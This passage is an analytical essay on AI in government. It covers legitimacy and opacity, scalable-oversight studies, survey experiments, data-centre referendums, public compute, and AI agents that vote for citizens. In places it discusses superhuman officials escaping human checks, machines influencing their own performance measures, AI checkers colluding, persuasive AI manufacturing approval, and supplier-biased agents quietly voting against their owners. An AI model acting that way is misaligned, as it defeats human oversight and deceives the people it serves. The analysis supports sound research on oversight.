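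In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk wants officials to justify an AI system as a whole to the public by explaining who gains, who loses and by what standard. Pamuk warns that publishing technical details gives power to the few experts who can read them, many of whom work for AI companies. Governments could instead tell each person what she would have to change to get a different decision. But a mother told by a child-protection system to move house or start psychiatric treatment will probably feel she has to obey, without learning whether the advice makes sense.

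One of Pamuk's examples is the algorithm that awarded school-leaving grades in England in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed, partly based on each school's past results. The regulator published a technical report of more than 300 pages. Students could see without reading it that a bright pupil at a weak school would lose out, and after a few days of protests the government dropped the algorithm.

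In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand more than its general rationale. He argues that both become harder as governments rely more on algorithms. He compares this to Amazon warehouses where software puts goods wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. The workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that governments could gradually reach the same point by adopting one useful system after another.

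*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them, and that algorithms may not have such duties. That seems right about algorithms, but the officials who use them still have duties. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that judges already consult AI and may have no obligation to say so. A judge who consults AI still owes the parties her reasons, and they can't ask how far it shaped those reasons if they don't know she used it.

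### Checks that fail together

Suppose a government has three separate checks on abuse of power, such as an auditor, a court and a parliamentary committee, and that each misses 10% of abuses. If they miss different ones at random, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If all three have the same blind spot, they miss the same 10%, and the second and third checks add nothing.

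Real checks probably miss some of the same abuses, but not all. Suppose three checks all miss the same 5% of abuses, and each misses another 5% at random, or 10% in total. Out of 1,000 abuses, about 50 would escape all three, compared with one if the checks were independent and 100 if they all missed the same abuses. Adding ten more checks of the same kind would still leave about 50, so a government would do better to find one check that works differently.

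Rost argues that a very large gap in ability between officials and their overseers would weaken many checks for the same reason. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question it and replace its governor. Disclosure by a superhuman official would help only if its overseers could understand it. Without that understanding, they also couldn't judge the official's answers to their questions or know when to punish it. Rost therefore expects accountability, legitimacy and non-domination to weaken together.

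This idea, the most useful in Rost's paper, applies to some checks more than others. Voters can dismiss a government without understanding its policies, and a five-year mandate expires whether or not anyone has found a fault. Such checks would at least limit how long a mistake could last. But voters who can't tell good performance from bad will sometimes dismiss a good official and keep a bad one, and they may not dare to dismiss one they depend on for food and electricity.

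People can also disobey a rule, which is one of the few checks on power that don't require them to understand the ruler's reasoning. Lazar notes that law leaves room for this, because it works mainly by telling people what to do and relying on most of them to do it. Software can remove that option. In Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city Lazar imagines, nothing happens when someone tries to steal or to send a forbidden message. The rulers don't need to announce their rules, and residents can't break one in public to win support for changing it.

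### Is the result built in?

Rost takes the six tests largely from democratic and republican theory, which already requires that people be able to understand and contest those who rule them. Rost defines the official as far beyond human ability, so it seems bound to fail these tests.

Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, since central banks mostly pass and COMPAS partly fails. That shows only that the tests can separate some human institutions from others, and the superhuman official might still have been bound to fail. Rost's better reply is that even if the result follows from the definitions, it reveals an assumption that these theories depend on and their defenders rarely state. Someone who wants to call such an official legitimate now knows that they need a different theory, perhaps one based only on outcomes.

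It is less clear that a very capable machine would have to be incomprehensible. Rost expects it would be, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways people can't, and requiring it to reason in human terms would remove that advantage. But finding an answer is different from defending it. Bitcoin's puzzles, for example, are hard to solve but easy to check. A machine might likewise compare a million pension schemes, recommend one, and make a case for it that a pensions specialist could follow in an afternoon.

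The specialist could check whether the case was sound but not whether it was complete. The case might omit a serious drawback that only the machine had detected, or a better scheme that the machine had rejected for reasons of its own. Human advisers can also leave things out, but other people as capable as they are can go through the same options and find what is missing.

### Judging by results

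Patients take medicines that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and it would be odd to tell them to choose a worse medicine because it is better understood. Lazar accepts this, but argues that medicine has three features that government by algorithm often lacks: researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing.

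Bail decisions show how testing can break down. If a court detains a man because a program rates him as dangerous, no one will ever know what he would have done if released. But Lazar may be too pessimistic about this example. New York assigns similar defendants to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance, and in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this to estimate how some of the people whom strict judges detained would have behaved. Their method needed a very large number of similar cases, which don't exist for a one-time decision such as how to reform a country's constitution.

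A good record is also weak evidence that a machine will avoid rare disasters. A machine with a 1% chance of a catastrophic mistake each year has about an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. People would need to see nearly 300 years without such a mistake to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a year.

Rost adds two problems that grow as the machine becomes more capable. Its decisions may change the world so much that people can't work out what would have happened without it. It may also predict how people will measure its performance and influence those measures. People could choose new measures, but they might need the machine's help to tell which ones reflected what they cared about.

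Judging by results therefore works best when a task is narrow and produces frequent outcomes, and when somebody else measures them. Setting interest rates comes close to meeting these conditions, and tasks that satisfy Tucker's requirement of a clear objective that legislators can monitor tend to meet them too. Rost similarly suggests confining a superhuman official to areas where people can assess outcomes.

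### Can a weaker judge check a stronger machine?

Citizens could ask a second AI system to check the first. Danaher considered giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the algorithms that govern them, but doubted it would help. People would depend on whoever built the assistant and might simply do what it told them. He discusses chess contests in which people teamed up with computers, and strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

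AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they study it by having a weaker judge assess a stronger system. In one method, debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to judge two-choice questions about stories they hadn't read. The judges got 84% right after hearing two people who had read the story argue for opposite answers, and 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that experiments with AI judges have also found debate more accurate than a single adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps weaker AI judges score the answers of stronger models.

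The weakest judges may do better with a method other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average, but worsened those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The weak judges apparently found it easier to check an agreement than to judge a sophisticated argument. Citizens facing a far more capable machine would be weak judges too. But two advisers can agree on a mistake, especially if they learned from the same data.

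How well oversight works depends heavily on how much more capable the system is than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had AI models of varying ability play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to keep a stronger system in check. They used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do if each one supervised a slightly stronger one. For a gap of 400 points on the chess rating scale, at which the stronger side would normally win about ten games in eleven, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. In all four, the success rate fell as the stronger system improved.

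These results support part of Rost's argument, since oversight got worse as the gap grew. They also show that the decline depends on the method of oversight, so institutions may be able to reduce it by choosing a better one. The results apply less to politics than to questions of fact. The researchers needed to know the right answers to score the judges, and a parliament deciding whether a pension reform is fair has no known right answer to check its decision against.

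*Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that judges may assume an AI system is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it, and so give it the benefit of the doubt. A judge who always defers to an untrustworthy system will often be wrong.

Some checks work even if the person judging can't see inside the system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives guarantees for a person who checks an AI's claims over several rounds. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Suppose both rates are 10%, and that every check carried out wrongly lets a false claim through. Then 19% of false claims survive one round. If the errors are independent, about 0.7% survive three rounds. But if the same person misunderstands the same kind of claim every time, at least 10% survive any number of rounds.

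Citizens who rely on one machine to check another have to trust that the two won't make the same mistakes or work together against them. They also have to trust whoever chose the checker. Lazar makes a similar point about the board that Facebook created to review its decisions on what users may post. The board often decides sensibly and follows careful procedures, but it has no authority to govern users because its power comes from the company and not from them.

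## Do people stop accepting a government they see as ruled by machines or their owners?

The evidence so far is indirect. A direct test would compare several similar countries in which computing power brought different amounts of political influence, and track for years whether citizens trusted their governments less, rejected election results or broke the law more often. No one has been able to do this yet. Researchers have instead asked people about decisions that AI makes or helps to make, and studied how people react to other kinds of unequal influence. Americans also held dozens of votes on data centres in 2026, which may or may not have been about political power.

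### Officials, machines or both

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave 1,198 British adults short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare claims and bail. Some read about human officials, and others read that AI would do routine parts of the work more efficiently. The AI version raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's sense that they were losing control of government, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

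Other participants read about the same benefits plus one of three warnings: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that its reasoning was opaque. Each warning lowered trust below the level for human officials. Among those warned about dependence, 82% felt a loss of control, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials. About two-thirds of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

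The design made large effects likely, because someone who has just read that the state may be unable to manage without AI will probably report a loss of control a minute later. Participants also got no warning about the faults of human officials. The result without warnings is more interesting because it suggests that people can trust a government more while feeling less in control of it.

Using AI seems to do little harm to officials' legitimacy when they keep the final decision. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites, partly using data on local opinion; in the other, a citizens' council did. Officials made the final decision in both. People rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale for how much say citizens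 had, but there was no detectable difference in how they rated the process or its results. Describing energy as a matter of national security made no detectable difference either. Few planning decisions involve a citizens' council, and AI might have compared better with an ordinary planning office.

That experiment did not test AI deciding alone, but Lünich and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred humans and AI deciding together to AI alone. *Do we want to be governed by algorithms?*, a survey of 3,077 Spanish adults by Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo, found that people ranked AI last as a way of making public decisions, behind elected representatives, experts and citizens themselves. They were mildly favourable to AI only for simple, routine tasks.

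People will also trade accuracy for speed. In *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), 987 Americans chose between public servants who took eight weeks to decide a welfare claim and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. When answering for themselves, they valued a one-week shorter wait as much as 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, on average. Welfare claimants were more reluctant to let AI decide, so a government that looked only at the average would overestimate acceptance among the people the AI's mistakes would hurt.

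### Do people mind who decides, or what they get?

The Spanish survey included an experiment that separates these two questions. Participants chose up to three projects for their region from a list, within a budget of €23 million. The researchers then told them, at random, that either a vote or an algorithm had made the decision, and showed half of them a result that matched their choices and half a result that didn't. *Either I win or nobody wins* reports that getting the preferred result far outweighed the effect of the procedure.

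The procedure did matter somewhat to the losers, who were most satisfied when an opaque algorithm had made the choice. People may mind losing to a machine less than being outvoted by other people, but the experiment can't show that. Nobody in it lost anything real, and the conference paper gives no effect sizes.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied a real but minor decision at a German university, the allocation of course topics to 329 students. The process was identical for everyone, but some students were told that a lecturer had run it and others that an AI had. What they were told made no difference to how fair they thought the process was, how much they trusted it or how they felt about it. Students who liked their topics rated it much higher, but this is weaker evidence of cause because the researchers didn't decide at random who would be pleased.

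People can also choose one kind of decision-maker but prefer the decisions of another. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute money among them, but participants rated the human's decisions more favourably.

A simple model shows what this could mean for a government. Suppose people's acceptance drops by d points when a machine decides, and rises by b points when they like the result. If a share h of people like the results of human government and a share m like the machine's, the machine gets more acceptance on average when

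b × (m − h) > d.

Nobody has measured b and d together for a real government. If d were 0.2 and b were 1.5 on a five-point scale, the machine would need to please only about 13 more people in every hundred. It might do that by being competent or by being persuasive.

But an average doesn't show whether the same people lose each time. If the losers change, most people will be pleased fairly often, but people who always lose, like the volunteers in the heating example, bear d every time and never get b. One-off experiments can't show how people react to losing repeatedly.

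### When other people have more influence

None of these experiments tested how people react when a machine's owner has more political influence than everyone else. The closest evidence comes from research on money and elections.

Whether or not Gilens and Page are right about the influence of the affluent, most Americans already believe that influence is unequal. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 80% said that large campaign donors had too much influence over members of Congress. In another survey that year, only 16% trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. Yet the US tax authority estimates that people voluntarily paid, on time, more than 80% of the tax they owed in every period it has studied since 2001. Employers deduct much of that tax before workers receive their wages, which partly explains the high rate. Still, people can think badly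 of a government for a long time and continue to obey it.

Low trust in government and a belief in unequal influence go together, but either could cause the other. Someone who dislikes the government for its handling of the economy may conclude that donors must be running it. David Primo and Jeffrey Milyo reported in *Campaign Finance and American Democracy* (2020) that changes to American states' campaign finance laws had no meaningful effect on trust. The laws may have failed to reduce donors' influence, or voters may not have noticed them.

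Evidence on obeying the law has a similar weakness. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that those who considered the authorities legitimate said they broke the law less. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) and concluded that this research had not established that fairer treatment causes people to obey.

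Experiments with small sums of money come closer to showing cause. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a game in which they could earn more by cheating a partner. A rule that penalised cheating increased cooperation more when the players had voted for it than when a computer imposed it, even after the researchers allowed for differences between groups that wanted the rule and groups that didn't. In a working paper, *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, Arno Apffelstaedt and Jana Freundt let people elect a rule for sharing income, but sometimes bought votes or excluded some voters. People were less willing to follow the rule after these corrupted elections. On average, their willingness fell about as much as if there had been no election.

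Even false reports of unfairness can reduce trust. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021), by Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues, found that showing Americans unfounded claims of voter fraud lowered their confidence in elections, and that fact-checks did little to restore it.

People probably become less willing to accept a result when they believe someone has rigged the process. An owner of computing power who bought votes would face this reluctance, but a sponsor who won every bill with better arguments might not, because no one would see a rule being broken. There is hardly any evidence on the second case.

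### The votes against data centres

Data centres are the most visible part of computing power, and many Americans turned against them in 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports a similar result, though it cites a CNBC count of 41 measures. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn their council's decision to rezone farmland, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

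Local governments had also been restricting data centres. Hunter (2026) reports in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that more than 300 local moratoriums were in force across 45 states by early November. Researchers counted 73 new ones in June but only 28 in September. Nationally, the share of people who opposed a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to half in October, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Exit polls found that about three-quarters of voters opposed one in their community. In the CBS poll, 62% of Republicans did.

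Is this a revolt against the political power of those who own the computers? Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the fight over who controls AI's power as a test of democratic accountability, while Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution. The polling mostly supports Mahoney. Lundry cites a national survey of 1,952 registered voters in which people gave these as their main worries:

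| Worry about data centres | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | 23% |
| Harm from AI | 15% |
| Strain on the electricity grid | 15% |
| Water use | 13% |

OpenAI paid for this survey, and it has an interest in finding that people worry more about their bills than about its products. "Harm from AI" could also mean lost jobs, dangerous machines or corrupted politics, so the table can't show how many people were thinking of political power.

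When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres in the country as a whole, they split evenly, 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town. This suggests that many opponents are worried mainly about local effects, such as noise or higher bills, and less about the owner's political power, which is the same whether a data centre stands in New Jersey or Nevada.

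There is some evidence on the other side. In the survey that OpenAI funded, 28% said a feeling that politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) reports anger about secret deals and campaigns to remove local officials. Lundry concludes that much of the anger is about who gets a say. But the measures that did worst, averaging 51%, would have given residents a say through general planning procedures and didn't mention data centres. Voters were much keener to stop data centres than to create a procedure for deciding about them.

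Offers of money have not won data centers much goodwill either. President Trump's "data center dividend" seems to have backfired, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). People also refuse money to accept many other kinds of unwanted facilities nearby, so their refusal doesn't necessarily mean they are defending a principle about power. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, found that about 51% of the Swiss residents surveyed would accept a nuclear waste store nearby, but only about 25% would once compensation was offered.

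The opposition to data centres is weak evidence that people reject a government when computing power brings political influence, because few of these voters were refusing to accept the government. They signed petitions, voted and mostly won, against some of the richest companies in the world. A better test would be whether voters still accepted the government if the companies built the data centres anyway.

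### Approval that a ruler can produce

People might also keep accepting such a government when they shouldn't. In one version of this, which Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success", AI improves services, people approve, and the state hands over more work until it can no longer manage without the machines. By the time citizens notice what they have lost, it may be too late to get it back.

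People who approve of a government because their benefits arrive on time haven't been deceived. Their approval is good evidence about the services, and someone who judges governments by results should count it in the government's favour. But their approval doesn't show whether they could remove the people in charge if the services got worse.

Persuasion is more troubling, because it can produce approval without better services. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Maja Adena and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled the radio, access to it reduced support for the Nazis. After Hitler became chancellor and the Nazis took control of broadcasting, radio helped the party recruit members. Nazi broadcasts backfired in places with little history of antisemitism, so even a ruler who controlled all broadcasting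 could not persuade everyone. Chatbots' effects on opinion fade within months, but a ruler could keep repeating the conversations and shut out anyone who disagreed.

People can be persuaded to accept decisions without being lied to. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and displays them to others. In an experiment with 181 people, seeing the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Such a display could help citizens accept losing to neighbours they now understand, but a ruler who always won could also use it to keep the losers from objecting.

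Some people say they approve of their government only because they are afraid. Surveys that ask Chinese citizens directly whether they support the Communist Party routinely find support above 90%. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick instead asked people how many statements in a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), they put support at between 50% and 70%, and consider that an upper limit. A government with enough computing power to read everyone's messages could make people even more careful about what they say.

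High approval is evidence that a government has a right to rule only if governments without that right are less likely to get it. Suppose that 80% of governments with a right to rule are popular, but only 20% of those without one. If you think a government is as likely to have that right as not, learning that it is popular should raise your confidence that it does from 50% to 80%. But if persuasive machines made 80% of the governments without that right popular too, learning that a government is popular should leave your confidence at 50%.

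The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a power doesn't help to justify it if that power produced the acceptance. Taken strictly, this would discount public acceptance of any state that runs schools, because schools shape what citizens accept. A milder test is whether people would still accept their government if they understood how they had come to accept it. Citizens who learned that their approval came from good hospitals would probably keep it, but many would be angry to learn that it came from a chatbot with secret instructions.

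The British experiment was a rough version of this test. People trusted a government that used AI well, but trusted it less than ordinary officials when they also read about how it might harm them. The researchers chose those warnings, and a different text might have reassured people instead. If one company or ministry ran most of the machines that people consulted, it would also supply much of the information they used to judge it.

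## Would giving everyone computing power make influence more equal?

People who get most of their information from one company's machines might judge that company more freely if they had machines of their own. Governments have begun to pay for public computing power. Some writers would go further and give every citizen a personal share of it, or an AI agent to act for them in politics. These remedies strengthen people who have little computing power without taking any from the largest holders.

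### What public programmes provide

The National Science Foundation leads the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and educators access to computers, data and AI models. The programme began as a pilot in January 2024. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. A new centre in San Diego will get $35 million over five years to run the programme. Most of that money is for coordination and support rather than chips.

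Applicants submit a three-page proposal, according to Granted AI, a grant-listing site. Reviewers consider small requests within two weeks and year-long projects once a month. The volunteers in the heating example could get time on these machines to fight a bill only if they could present the work as research or teaching.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot started with about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 5,000 H100 chips. Companies supply part of this computing power, and NSF counts more than 25 private partners. NSF announced that one of them, Voltage Park, had promised a million hours of H100 time, equivalent to running 114 chips for a year. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, provides that much computing in less than an hour.

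Europe's plans are much larger. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for start-ups, established companies, universities and public authorities. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the budget as up to €10 billion of public money, which the EU hopes will attract another €20 billion from investors.

No gigafactory exists yet. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had moved the November deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids may mean little, because bidders often wait until the last day. The deadline for the four smaller sites then moved again, to February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more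 time to approve their budgets.

Industry-led consortia will build and run the sites, and governments will be customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the terms. The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that. Public authorities receive a guaranteed share of the time, and the operator sells the rest. The buyers may include the American cloud companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. Bidders that start with a few big customers must explain how they will find more European customers.

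### Dividing the machines equally

Suppose a government divided all its public computing power equally among the population. Europe's smaller gigafactories must eventually have at least three times as many advanced chips as its best existing public AI site, and the larger ones at least four times as many. Agence Europe puts the requirement for the larger sites at 100,000 chips, which implies 75,000 for the smaller ones. Four smaller sites and three larger ones would therefore need at least 600,000 chips in total. The table treats every chip as an H100, although the gigafactories will probably have faster ones.

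| | US pilot at its start | All seven gigafactories at minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 | 600,000 |
| Population | 340 million | 450 million |
| Each person's share per year | 8 minutes of one chip | 12 hours of one chip |
| Colossus 2 compared with the whole public stock | 220 times | 1.8 times |
| Colossus 2 compared with one person's share | 75 billion times | 825 million times |

The European column overstates each person's share, because governments will have bought only part of the computing time. If they bought a third of it, that share would be about four hours. Colossus 2 is also only one site, and SpaceX isn't among the five largest owners.

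Some writers would rather manage computing power as a commons, a resource that its users govern together. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had survived for generations under rules their users made. The successful ones tended to have clear membership, monitoring, mild penalties for a first offence, and a way for the people affected to change the rules. Computing power resembles a fishery in one respect, because when one person uses an hour of chip time, nobody else can use that hour.

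*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's principles to AI and mentions the American resource and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, as examples of pooled compute. Both define who may use the machines, but the planned American user forum would only collect feedback, not let users decide who gets time. Both examples are closer to a public library than to the fisheries Ostrom studied, where users helped make the rules.

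In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that one person, one vote assumed citizens brought roughly equal mental capacity to a decision, and that this assumption weakens when capacity depends on which model someone can run. Lovén favours a federation of public-compute cooperatives, but warns that providing only open models or only chips may be worse than providing neither. Publishing models without providing chips leaves the owners of chips in control. If a cooperative has chips but depends on a company's closed model, whoever runs the cooperative becomes the gatekeeper. The argument is plausible, but Lovén has no measurements to support it.

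### What if people sell their shares?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a slice of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate, as TechSpot reported. In 2026 he was still talking about collective ownership "in compute or in equities", according to Weeks. If the slice were in a company's own data centre, the company's terms would limit its value.

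Suppose every European could sell the 12 hours in the table at €2 an hour. Each share would bring in about €23 a year, and many people would reasonably take the money. If 80% of them sold to the owner of Colossus 2, that owner would pay about €8.4 billion a year to use 480,000 more chips. Citizens' combined holding would fall from 35% of the two stocks together to 7%.

Selling would not have been an obvious mistake for anyone, because one person's 12 hours could hardly affect politics. But the sales harm everyone else, including people who kept their shares and now face a stronger opponent. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) makes a similar point about capital in general, as one reason a state might hand out assets and restrict their sale instead of paying people cash.

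Equal shares can quickly become unequal, as they did in Russia. In 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Many people who needed cash sold theirs for very little, and managers and financiers collected enough vouchers to take control of large firms.

A state could instead let people give their compute away but not sell it. Seattle does something similar with money, sending residents vouchers that they can give only to candidates for city office. If ten million Europeans gave their allowances to one campaign, it could use about 13,000 chips. A campaign's compute would then depend on its number of supporters rather than on wealth, which is much closer to political equality. But secret payments for "donations" would be hard to prevent, as they are with votes.

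Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens a switch that could shut down some of the machines, which would restore something like the power to strike. An allowance of chip time would help people but give them much less leverage than a switch. Building off-switches into critical infrastructure would clearly be risky, and Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

### An agent for every citizen

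Most people would not know what to do with 12 hours of chip time, but an AI agent could use it for them. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an agent that votes on every law. This would make direct democracy possible in a large country, where nobody has time to read all the bills.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, explain in more detail how such agents could work. They want to try them first on people who invest through mutual funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf at company meetings. Hélène Landemore, who defends the wisdom of diverse crowds, is one of the researchers. The process has four steps:

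1. The agent asks its owner about their background and views, with open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. A long interview probably works better than a short form.
2. When a proposal arrives, the agent reads it and estimates the probability that its owner would support it.
3. The system adds up these probabilities, giving each person a weight. In a fund, weight depends on how much money someone has invested. In Lavi's scheme, everyone counts equally.
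4. The agent tells its owner how it voted and why. The owner can correct it, and it uses the correction next time.

In symbols, support for a proposal is

v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ,

where v is a person's share of the votes and p is the probability that they are in favour. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding, but this can change the result. Suppose that 60 of 100 citizens each have a 55% chance of supporting a bill and the other 40 have a 10% chance. With rounding, the bill passes by 60 votes to 40. Without it, support is only 37%, which is also how many people would be expected to vote for the bill themselves. Whoever chose the rounding rule would have decided the outcome.

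In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall wants agents to do more than vote. He imagines them watching school board meetings, commenting on regulations, claiming benefits and tracking what representatives do between elections. By "political superintelligence" he means tools that help citizens and governments understand the world, weigh trade-offs and contest power. He compares cheap intelligence to the cheap information that came with printing, but acknowledges that no amount of intelligence will settle conflicts of values.

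### How well would an agent know its owner?

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a standard social survey as each person would. The model matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

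*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), by Jairo Gudiño and colleagues, describes a Brazilian test that came closer to voting. People chose between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. A model that had learned some of a person's choices predicted their other choices better than the assumption that people always back their own side's policies. An agent could therefore represent a left-wing voter who disagrees with her party about taxes, which her party can't do on that issue. But these tests covered opinions on short statements, and a real bill may run to hundreds of pages.

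In Hall's own experiment with shareholder votes, his AI system matched professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its advice. The sponsor with the most resources could therefore test thousands of drafts to find the one that gets the most agents' votes. Matching advisers' recommendations also doesn't show that an agent reflects its owner's views. Other experiments at Hall's lab found that agents' stated political views shifted after repetitive work, which would be a serious fault in an agent that had to read bills all day.

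Mistakes might also be more common for some groups than others. Fulay and colleagues cite research in which language models predicted the views of majority groups better than those of minorities, though detailed information about each person seems to reduce this gap.

### Who steers the agents?

Random mistakes by agents would rarely matter in a large electorate. Suppose 52% of people oppose a bill, and each agent has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way. The mistakes mostly cancel out, and 51.6% of the agents vote against. Now suppose the agents make no random mistakes, but their supplier has biased them so that 5% of the agents whose owners oppose the bill vote for it. Opposition falls to 49.4% and the bill passes. Each opponent would see her agent get such a vote wrong only about one time in 20, and the agent would give a fluent explanation when it did.

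Hall recognises this danger. He asks whether an agent would faithfully file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on, and wants technical guarantees that would reveal disloyalty. He discloses that he advises Meta and a cryptocurrency investment firm.

The usual reply is open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Citizens could choose among hosts, and researchers could test a model without the developer's permission. But a citizen who can't afford to run a model still has to trust a host, and every test may miss a hidden bias. Goodman argues that freedom for users may require rules on the infrastructure they depend on, such as a duty to serve all customers on fair terms. Using several unrelated models would also help, because a single supplier could then bias only some of the votes.

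Richer people could buy better agents. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, describes using up the allowance on a $20-a-month AI plan when the next plan costs $100 for five times as much use. In Lavi's scheme, a better agent might understand its owner's interests better, but it would still have one vote. Richer people have a greater advantage when agents draft amendments, find allies and persuade other people's agents, because nothing limits how much influence the extra capability can win.

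Citizens might also lose the habit of judging for themselves. Fulay and colleagues reply that small investors have little influence to lose. When Vanguard, a large fund company, let some of them choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did. Agents that explain surprising votes might get more people interested. The reply is weaker for general elections, in which many citizens vote, than for individual laws, which most never vote on.

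Fulay and colleagues also suggest that agents could eventually vote as their owners would with more time and knowledge. That makes disloyalty harder to detect, because a vote against an owner's wishes could be defended as the one she would have cast if she had known more. Predicting only what she thinks now is a less ambitious task for an agent, but easier to check.

Lavi's answer on privacy is the weakest part of the proposal. She suggests that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and that they may not need it once power is widely distributed. But secret ballots also protect people from employers and relatives, and they make votes hard to buy because sellers can't prove how they voted. If an agent reports its votes, a seller could show the buyer that report as proof, or let the buyer fill in the interview.

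### Enough or equal?

Giving everyone the same amount of compute does not make their influence equal if they start with very different amounts. Suppose the sponsor of the heating bill has 1,000 units of compute and the volunteers have one. If the state gives each side another ten, the ratio between them falls from 1,000 to about 92. With r at 0.5 in Tullock's formula, the volunteers' chance of winning at least one of ten bills rises from 27% to 63%, although they would still lose about nine bills in ten. If the state instead doubled what each side had, the volunteers' chances would not change.

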